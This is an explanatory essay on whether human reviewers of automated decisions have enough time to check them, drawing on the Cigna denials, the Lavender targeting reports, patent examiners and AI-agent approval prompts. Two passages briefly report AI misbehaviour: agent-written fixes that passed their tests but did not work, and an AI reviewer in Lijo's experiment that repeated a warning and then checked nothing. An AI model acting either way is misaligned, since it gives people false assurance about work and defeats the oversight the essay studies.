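In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment claims in two months of 2022, after an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal company documents. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis and flagged any mismatch. According to former employees, the doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

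At 1.2 seconds each, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have occupied about 90 doctors full-time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period. Even working on nothing else for seven hours every working day, the director would have had about eight seconds for each claim, and so could not have reviewed them properly, however diligent.

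Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

The documents do not show how many denials were wrong. In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency, and an outside doctor overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Two months after its investigation, ProPublica quoted a letter in which a congressional committee chair wrote that about 80% of appealed denials under some other Cigna plans were reversed. Those denials were for requests for approval before treatment, and people probably appeal the denials that look most mistaken, so 80%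 is not an estimate of the error rate here. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal these denials, so its doctors would rarely have learned of a mistake.

State law already required more than a signature. California's regulations call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who only approved the software's output would have difficulty complying with its rules. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna members later sued in California, arguing that the company had not reviewed their claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively.

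### Twenty seconds for a military target

In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza describe Lavender, a system that rated how likely people were to be militants and, at its peak, marked 37,000 as potential targets. One officer said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage". The officers said that for alleged junior militants, the only required check of the machine's identification was whether the person was male. The officers had a separate procedure for estimating how many civilians a strike would kill.

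According to the same sources, the army had checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found that about 10% of the people it marked were not members of Hamas. Checking for a male voice could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. The check had a d′ of 0 for that kind of error, so listening for a minute would have been no better than listening for 20 seconds.

The officer described doing "dozens" of these checks a day. Sixty of them would take only 20 minutes, so the number of targets alone does not explain why each check was so short. The officers had other work, but another source said that alleged junior militants were not worth an officer's time. In an earlier report that The Conversation cites, an Israeli intelligence source said it was "not feasible at all" to have a person review every AI-generated target.

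The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 Magazine that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify each target. The military also told the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

Part of the disagreement could arise because the military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. That cannot explain why they disagree about whether the system rated people at all. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that the reported haste probably came from automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue.

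### The same patent examiner with less time

These reports cannot show what the same reviewers would have decided with more time. The US Patent Office provides a better comparison, because its examiners get fewer hours for each application as they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through their promotions, using 1.4 million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012.

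Between the lowest and highest grades in the analysis, examiners' time allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2 for simple tools, and from 45.1 to 23.4 for artificial intelligence. Examiners granted 17.9 percentage points more of their applications at the highest grade than at the lowest. After the researchers controlled for years of experience, the increase was nearly eight points.

Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions when they had less time. They made fewer obviousness rejections, which take especially long because the examiner often has to combine several earlier documents. In the 2017 journal version, Frakes and Wasserman add that the extra patents were of below-average quality, which makes it less likely that the examiners had become better at recognising good applications.

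Supervisors also check senior examiners less closely, which could itself make the examiners more lenient. However, grant rates rose at earlier promotions too, which cut examiners' time without giving them more authority. The study used the hours the office allotted, so it does not show exactly how long each examiner spent.

An American patent examiner has to grant an application unless they can give a reason to refuse it. Cigna's doctors received claims that the software had already marked for denial. Reviewers who ran out of time would tend to grant patents and deny claims, because those outcomes needed no further work.

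### Approving what an AI agent does

People who use AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, face a similar workload. An agent changing a company's software may request permission before it deletes a file or runs a command. The person who answers is overseeing the agent but also wants the job finished.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper draws on earlier research and users' own accounts, and does not measure how many harmful actions people let through.

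Reading the prompt is often the smallest part of the check. To judge whether deleting a file is safe, the user may need to know what the file contains, why the agent wants to delete it and what the agent has already changed. A user who gets 200 prompts in a day and spends 30 seconds on each needs an hour and 40 minutes, and some of those decisions would take much longer to check properly. A faster agent can send more prompts, which increases the total time the user needs.

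*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. The developers began overseeing the agent before it started, by restricting what it could do and planning the work with it. They also watched it work and reviewed the results.

The agent's code was difficult to review, and developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers also assumed that the agent would do what its plan said. Passing a test shows only that the code works in the situations the test covers. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agent-written fixes that passed their tests but did not work.

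Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers settle for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". Interviews are good evidence that experienced people use these shortcuts, but not of how often they do so or how many errors they miss. Twelve of the developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ.

Some reviewers use AI to do their reviews. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade OpenAI's answers lost their jobs for having AI do it.

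### What the rules require of a reviewer

The main legal texts and official guidance on overseeing automated decisions in the EU, the UK and Colorado don't specify a minimum review time.

| Text | What a reviewer needs | Time for review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understanding of the system, competence, training, authority, and a way to override it | No minimum | High-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
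| European Data Protection Supervisor's paper | Information, a way to intervene, authority and suitable intentions | "appropriate and sufficient time" | Advice |
| UK data protection law and guidance | Meaningful involvement, with the authority and competence to disagree | No minimum | In force |
| Colorado's automated-decision rules | Independent review of other information, authority and expertise | "the time reasonably necessary" | Adopted, not yet final |

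Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This doubles the number of checks, but the requirement doesn't specify how long each should take.

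These duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The later date would normally apply to software that checks head scans, because it is a medical device. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it for every decision.

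*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), addresses that gap more directly. The EDPS monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, and its paper offers practical advice without interpreting the law. It rejects the assumptions that reviewers always know what to do, have real authority to disagree, and can step in whenever the system fails. It also notes that the time needed depends on the question. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether the driver is breaking the law.

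In two of its examples, reviewers had the power to disagree but worked under conditions that discouraged it. Advisers in Polish job centres could change an algorithm's classification of a job seeker, but they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials were responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many processed the notices without a proper review, under targets that rewarded quantity over accuracy.

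In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". If such a decision is significant, the people affected have a right to safeguards, including a way to contest it and have a person look at it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says in its guidance that reviewers must weigh the recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority and competence to reject it. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its output, the decision may count as solely automated even though a person approved it.

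### Colorado makes time part of the evidence

Colorado's rules come closest to making the length of a review a legal question. The state's attorney general adopted them on 19 November 2026, and *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the text. If an employer sees an AI system's score, ranking or recommendation before or while making a hiring decision, the rules presume that this output materially influenced the decision, and the state's automated-decision law then applies.

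An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information. The evidence can include whether that person had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do the review. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager interviews each candidate and reads work samples as well as looking at the AI's scores. The employer can probably rebut the presumption in that case, but not if the manager hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else.

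The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated. If the law applies, rejected candidates can ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days without using AI. Employers therefore need staff time for these reviews as well as for the original decisions.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* exempts systems that only summarise, organise or present information for a person, as long as they do not produce a score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. An employer could therefore avoid the law's duties by removing the score, which would also stop the score from swaying the recruiter.

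The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Staney reports that a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. The attorney general has also promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around.

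Colorado's list of evidence also includes the employer having made a decision that went against the AI's output. Such a decision can show that reviewers are free to disagree, but not how well they review. If the system is rarely wrong, a careful reviewer might find nothing to reverse in a few hundred cases, while a careless one could reverse some by rejecting sound recommendations at random.

Staffing records can be strong evidence of how little time reviewers had. If three recruiters handled 2,000 ranked applicants in a seven-hour day, they spent at most 38 seconds on each applicant on average, regardless of the employer's policy. Records of how long each file was open are weaker evidence of a proper review, because a recruiter can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it.

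## Designing and testing a check that fits the time available

An organisation can work out whether a proper review is possible before it puts anyone in the job. It starts by listing what the overseer has to do in each case: sense that something is wrong, find the place, understand the problem, and act. It then times each step and compares the total with the time available:

time to sense + locate + understand + act + time for the action to take effect ≤ time before harm

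The time before harm runs from when the overseer receives the case or alert, which may be well after the system went wrong. The step times on the left should come from slower members of the team, because about half of overseers will need longer than the typical time. People also do some steps at the same time, so timing the whole check is worthwhile as well as timing its parts.

If the check takes too long, the organisation can slow the process, have the machine reach a safe state by itself, review fewer cases more fully, or stop claiming that a person checks every case. It can also ask overseers to work faster, but only if tests show that the faster check still works.

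### A car that hands over control

If a self-driving car travelling at 100 km/h detects a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead while its driver is reading, the driver has 5.4 seconds before the car reaches it. In the driving experiments, people took about three seconds on average to look up, take the wheel and check the mirrors, and needed at least eight seconds to notice hazards as accurately as drivers already in control. The driver therefore doesn't have enough time to check the road that accurately, even with a louder alert.

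A lower speed helps. At 50 km/h, the same 150 metres takes 10.8 seconds, which leaves the driver just under three seconds to steer or brake after the first eight. The car could also stop by itself, in a distance of

stopping distance = v² / 2a

where v is the speed and a is the rate of braking. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, braking at 3 metres per second squared stops the car in about 129 metres, short of the lorry. The driver can then take over without a deadline. A car standing in a motorway lane is a hazard too, so it should pull onto the hard shoulder if it can.

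The carmaker can also limit handovers to situations the car can predict. If the car's mapped route ends at an exit two kilometres away, alerting the driver immediately gives them 72 seconds, more than the 20 to 40 seconds drivers may need to stabilise the car fully. For the lorry, the carmaker should stop counting the driver as a safeguard and show that the car's own braking is good enough.

### A service that reads chest X-rays

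In an image-reading service, a single case can usually wait a few minutes, but the queue can be too long for staff to check every case properly. Suppose software clears 600 chest X-rays a day as normal. A radiologist needs four minutes to check one properly, including the referral and any earlier X-ray, so checking them all would take 40 hours. Two radiologists have 14 hours between them, or 84 seconds per X-ray.

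That may be enough, and the service can find out by testing its radiologists at several speeds. If it isn't, letting X-rays wait helps only with a temporary rush. Here the radiologists can properly read only 210 a day, so the backlog would grow by 390 a day. The service could also adopt a safe state in which nobody treats an X-ray as clear until a radiologist has read it. This protects patients from a wrong "normal" result, but with two radiologists most of them would wait longer and longer.

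The remaining choice is to read 210 X-rays fully and tell the clinics that software alone cleared the rest. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that monitoring can cover every output or only selected samples. They also say the EU AI Act requires oversight while the system is in use, so reviewing a sample weeks later may not be enough. The software can still check all 600 X-rays for errors that don't require a radiologist to spot, such as the wrong date.

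### What a first impression can contribute

A glance at every X-ray could help the radiologists choose which ones to read. Suppose the software is wrong about six of the 600, and a full reading catches 89% of errors, as it would at a d′ of 2.5 with no bias. Glancing at each X-ray and rating it takes ten seconds, or 100 minutes a day for all 600, which leaves time for full readings of the 185 rated most suspicious.

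| How the service chooses X-rays to read | Full readings | Errors caught per day, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with no glance | 210 | 1.9 |
| By a glance with a d′ of 0 | 185 | 1.7 |
| By a glance with a d′ of 0.5 | 185 | 2.7 |
| By a glance with a d′ of 1.0 | 185 | 3.7 |

Even a weak first impression is better than a random choice, but a worthless one wastes reading time. Because the radiologists always read 185 X-rays, they can't become more reluctant to flag cases as errors get rarer. The calculation optimistically assumes that the mistakes radiologists make at a glance are unrelated to those they make in a full reading.

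This arrangement is only a proposal, as is the suggestion from Brennan's team to flash each mammogram before the normal reading. Gandomkar and colleagues concluded that first impressions are too inconsistent for clinical use. A service that tried either plan would have to use a glance only to prompt another look, never to clear a patient.

Researchers have tested whether a first impression adds anything to a normal reading, but only in the laboratory. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, 19 radiologists rated 60 mammogram cases twice, once after a half-second glance and once after a normal reading. For the cancers, the two ratings had almost no correlation (0.01), so the first impression was not just a weaker version of the later judgement. The researchers then multiplied each radiologist's two ratings. A case rated 3 out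 of 5 on the normal reading and 80 out of 100 on the glance therefore scores 240, higher than the 200 for a case rated 4 and 50.

The combined score was more accurate for 17 of the 19 radiologists, and AUC rose by about 3% on average. When the researchers averaged the radiologists' ratings, the AUC was 0.93 for full readings and 0.96 for the combined score. With only 19 cancers, the margins of error overlapped.

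In the same experiment, averaging all 19 first impressions gave an AUC of 0.85, while a single radiologist who read the cases normally averaged about 0.90. If there is time for one normal reading, that is probably a better use of it than many quick ones.

Pooling proper readings can help further. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined radiologists' independent assessments of mammograms, for example by majority vote. This caught more cancers than single radiologists did and recalled fewer healthy women. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* reports that a simple vote among users of an image-labelling app was 78.2% accurate, compared with 74.7% for one dermatologist. Giving more weight to people who had done well in training added another three or four percentage points.

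Researchers have also combined the pooled first impressions of 53 radiologists with two deep-learning tools. A second experiment in *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* found a similar benefit for one such tool, whose AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.88. The effect of adding a single radiologist's impressions ranged from a loss of about 6% in AUC to a gain of 14%, so a hospital would need to test each radiologist first. The set had only 80 cases, 20 of them cancers, and the result doesn't show how the method would work in a clinic.

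### When a check is worth its cost

Even if there is time for a check, it may cost more than it saves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives an example in which a reviewer checks nine figures in a financial brief. Looking up each figure takes three minutes, and an error that escapes costs ten hours of work later. A full check takes 27 minutes and catches every error, so it pays when

error rate × 600 minutes > 27 minutes

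which means when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. An imperfect check needs a higher error rate to pay. If it caught only 69% of errors, the threshold would be about 6.5%, even before counting the cost of false alarms.

For the X-ray service, the same calculation gives how harmful an error must be to justify a check. At an error rate of 1%, a four-minute reading that catches 89% of errors is worthwhile if missing an error is worse than losing about seven and a half hours of work, as it clearly is when the error is a missed tumour. Lijo does not set a standard value for the harm an error does, because a wrong figure in one document can matter far more than in another.

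A partial check can be worth doing when a full one isn't. In Lijo's experiment, reviewers caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. At these rates, the first lookup is worth making whenever more than about 1.6% of briefs contain an error. The percentages are rough because each number of lookups was tested on only 25 faulty briefs. The result still suggests that an overseer with little time should start with the detail most likely to reveal a serious error.

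Lijo also models how long a sensible reviewer would keep looking. If it takes an average of κ minutes to find an error that is there, repairing it costs R minutes and missing it costs c, then the best checking time is

V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Let q be the error rate and q† the rate below which checking isn't worth the time. If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, q† is about 0.85%. The reviewer should then spend about 12 minutes on each case if 10% of cases contain errors, and about 4 minutes if 2% do. Either way, about 0.85% of cases will still contain an error after review. If reviewers shorten their checks this way as the machine improves, the work gets faster but no more accurate until the machine's own error rate falls below q†.

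The reviewers in these experiments were copies of an AI model with time penalties written into their instructions, so the results don't show how people would behave. When Lijo told the model that 3% of briefs were wrong, but the true figure was 30%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews. Errors remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs, compared with none when the model was given the true rate. This saved about 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes. A warning that the 3% figure was unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model repeated the warning and then checked nothing.

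An organisation therefore needs good evidence of the error rate before it stops checking. To find how many cases it needs to check, it can divide 3 by the error rate it wants to rule out, which gives about 67 cases for 4.5% and 300 for 1%. If it finds no errors in that many cases, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below that threshold. The cases have to be typical of the work, and the result no longer applies once the system or its inputs change.

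### Errors that appear only across many cases

An overseer who looks at one case at a time can't see a change in the error rate. Suppose the X-ray service fully reads 50 randomly chosen X-rays a day, and the software's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The radiologists would find one error a day instead of one every two days, which nobody would notice in a week. Over 60 working days, they would find about 60 errors instead of 30. The change would then be clear, because a count of about 30 usually varies by only five or six by chance. With 200 readings a day, it would be equally clear after three weeks.

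The sample has to be random. If radiologists read only the X-rays that look suspicious, they will find more errors per reading, but they won't know how common errors are overall. The service could use some of its readings for a random sample and the rest for X-rays that look suspicious.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers, partly for this reason. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist overrides software that wrongly reports "no bleed". In systemic oversight, people look at many outputs together and change the system or the way staff use it. For example, a clinical safety officer might find that the software has become less accurate and have it retrained. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital compliance officer uses patients' reports to require retraining.

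Systemic oversight can also reveal unfairness, such as a gap between two groups' selection rates that no single job application shows. It is too slow to help a patient whose bleed the software has just missed, so it can't replace a real-time check where one is possible. The layers of oversight need a clear division of work. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two overseers, they found a risk that each would leave responsibility to the other.

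People who review cases afterwards also need to see that their work has an effect. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback mattered. A filter for choosing conversations made the task more interesting but didn't remove this doubt. The lecturer had used their feedback to update the assistant only once, and changes to the interface couldn't fix that problem.

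### Testing with planted errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of assessing oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that overseers have had training and that there is a stop button, or testers can measure whether overseers detect and override a system's errors. The paper suggests using a checklist first and a test if the results are unclear. When reviews last only seconds, a test seems necessary from the start, because a trained person with a working stop button can still miss nearly every error.

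Airports already run such tests during normal work. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of bombs, guns and knives into X-rays of passengers' bags, then tells the screener whether they caught the fake threat. Under EU rules, many airports retrain and retest screeners whose hit rate is too low. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one airport. Testers should also record how many harmless bags each screener stops.

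The test should match the real job's pace, caseload and error rate. Planted errors raise the error rate, which makes people more likely to report problems, so testers should add as few as they can.

Each step needs its own score. If overseers flag 80 of 100 planted errors, point to the right place in 55 and correct 30 before the deadline, the 80% hit rate leaves out 50 of the 70 failures. In 25 cases they sensed or guessed that something was wrong but didn't find it, so a better display or more time to search might help. In another 25 they found the error but didn't fix it in time, perhaps because they didn't understand it or the override was slow.

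Testers should also compare how the overseer and machine perform as a pair with how the machine performs alone, using machines that perform well, moderately and badly. The Ohio State nursing study showed how much the result can depend on the machine's performance. The table shows an invented overseer who, in a yes-or-no task, rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones however well the machine performs.

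| Machine alone | Machine with overseer |
|---|---|
| 95% correct | 88.5% correct |
| 75% correct | 82.5% correct |
| 50% correct | 75% correct |

This overseer would seem worth removing if tested with only the best machine, and indispensable if tested with only the worst. Another reason to test all three conditions is that real overseers may change how often they reject outputs as the machine gets worse, or may fail to when they should.

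### Cost, artificial cases and overseers who learn the test

The main objection to such tests is that they take a lot of resources. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that they require expertise, may not carry over from one setting to another, and may need repeating whenever the system or the staff change. Planting the errors can add fairly little work. In a benefits office that makes 2,000 decisions a day, adding 1% more cases with planted errors would add 20 cases and 100 minutes of checking a day.

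Getting a reliable score for each person takes longer than testing the whole arrangement. With 100 planted errors, a hit rate of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. An official who checks 84 decisions a day would need almost six months to see 100 planted errors, but a team of 24 would see them in five days. It makes sense to test the whole arrangement first and to score individuals only as results build up.

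Planted errors can also be easier to catch than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's test images, and the screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. Some fake threats seemed to pass through other objects, and some were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. About 65% of the images of loose items in a tray looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of a bag or suitcase. The 88% hit rate therefore probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch, but it can still help compare screeners.

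The system's past mistakes are the best source of realistic test cases, but testers can use only the mistakes that somebody found, so they still have to invent some cases. They should report results for each kind of error, because an average can hide a weakness. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of errors in which one company's figure appeared under another's name, but only 44–67% of the other kinds.

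The last objection is that overseers will learn to recognise the test and be more careful when they think they are taking one. Forensic laboratories have the same problem. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, which can inflate their accuracy. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 comparison in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on declared ones.

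Hundl and colleagues show that a laboratory can disguise its tests well. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, a separate quality team invents suspects, gives them plausible addresses and real police case numbers, and submits the evidence through the police property room. Between 2015 and 2018, the team submitted 973 test cases. The laboratory completed 901, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests. Some analysts may have had suspicions they didn't report.

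The team also had to keep invented evidence out of real investigations. For fingerprint tests, staff registered their own prints under false names in a local database and used only offences such as burglary, because examiners don't search state or national records for prints from those offences. A benefits office that planted wrong refusals would need a similar barrier to keep any that its officials missed from reaching real applicants.
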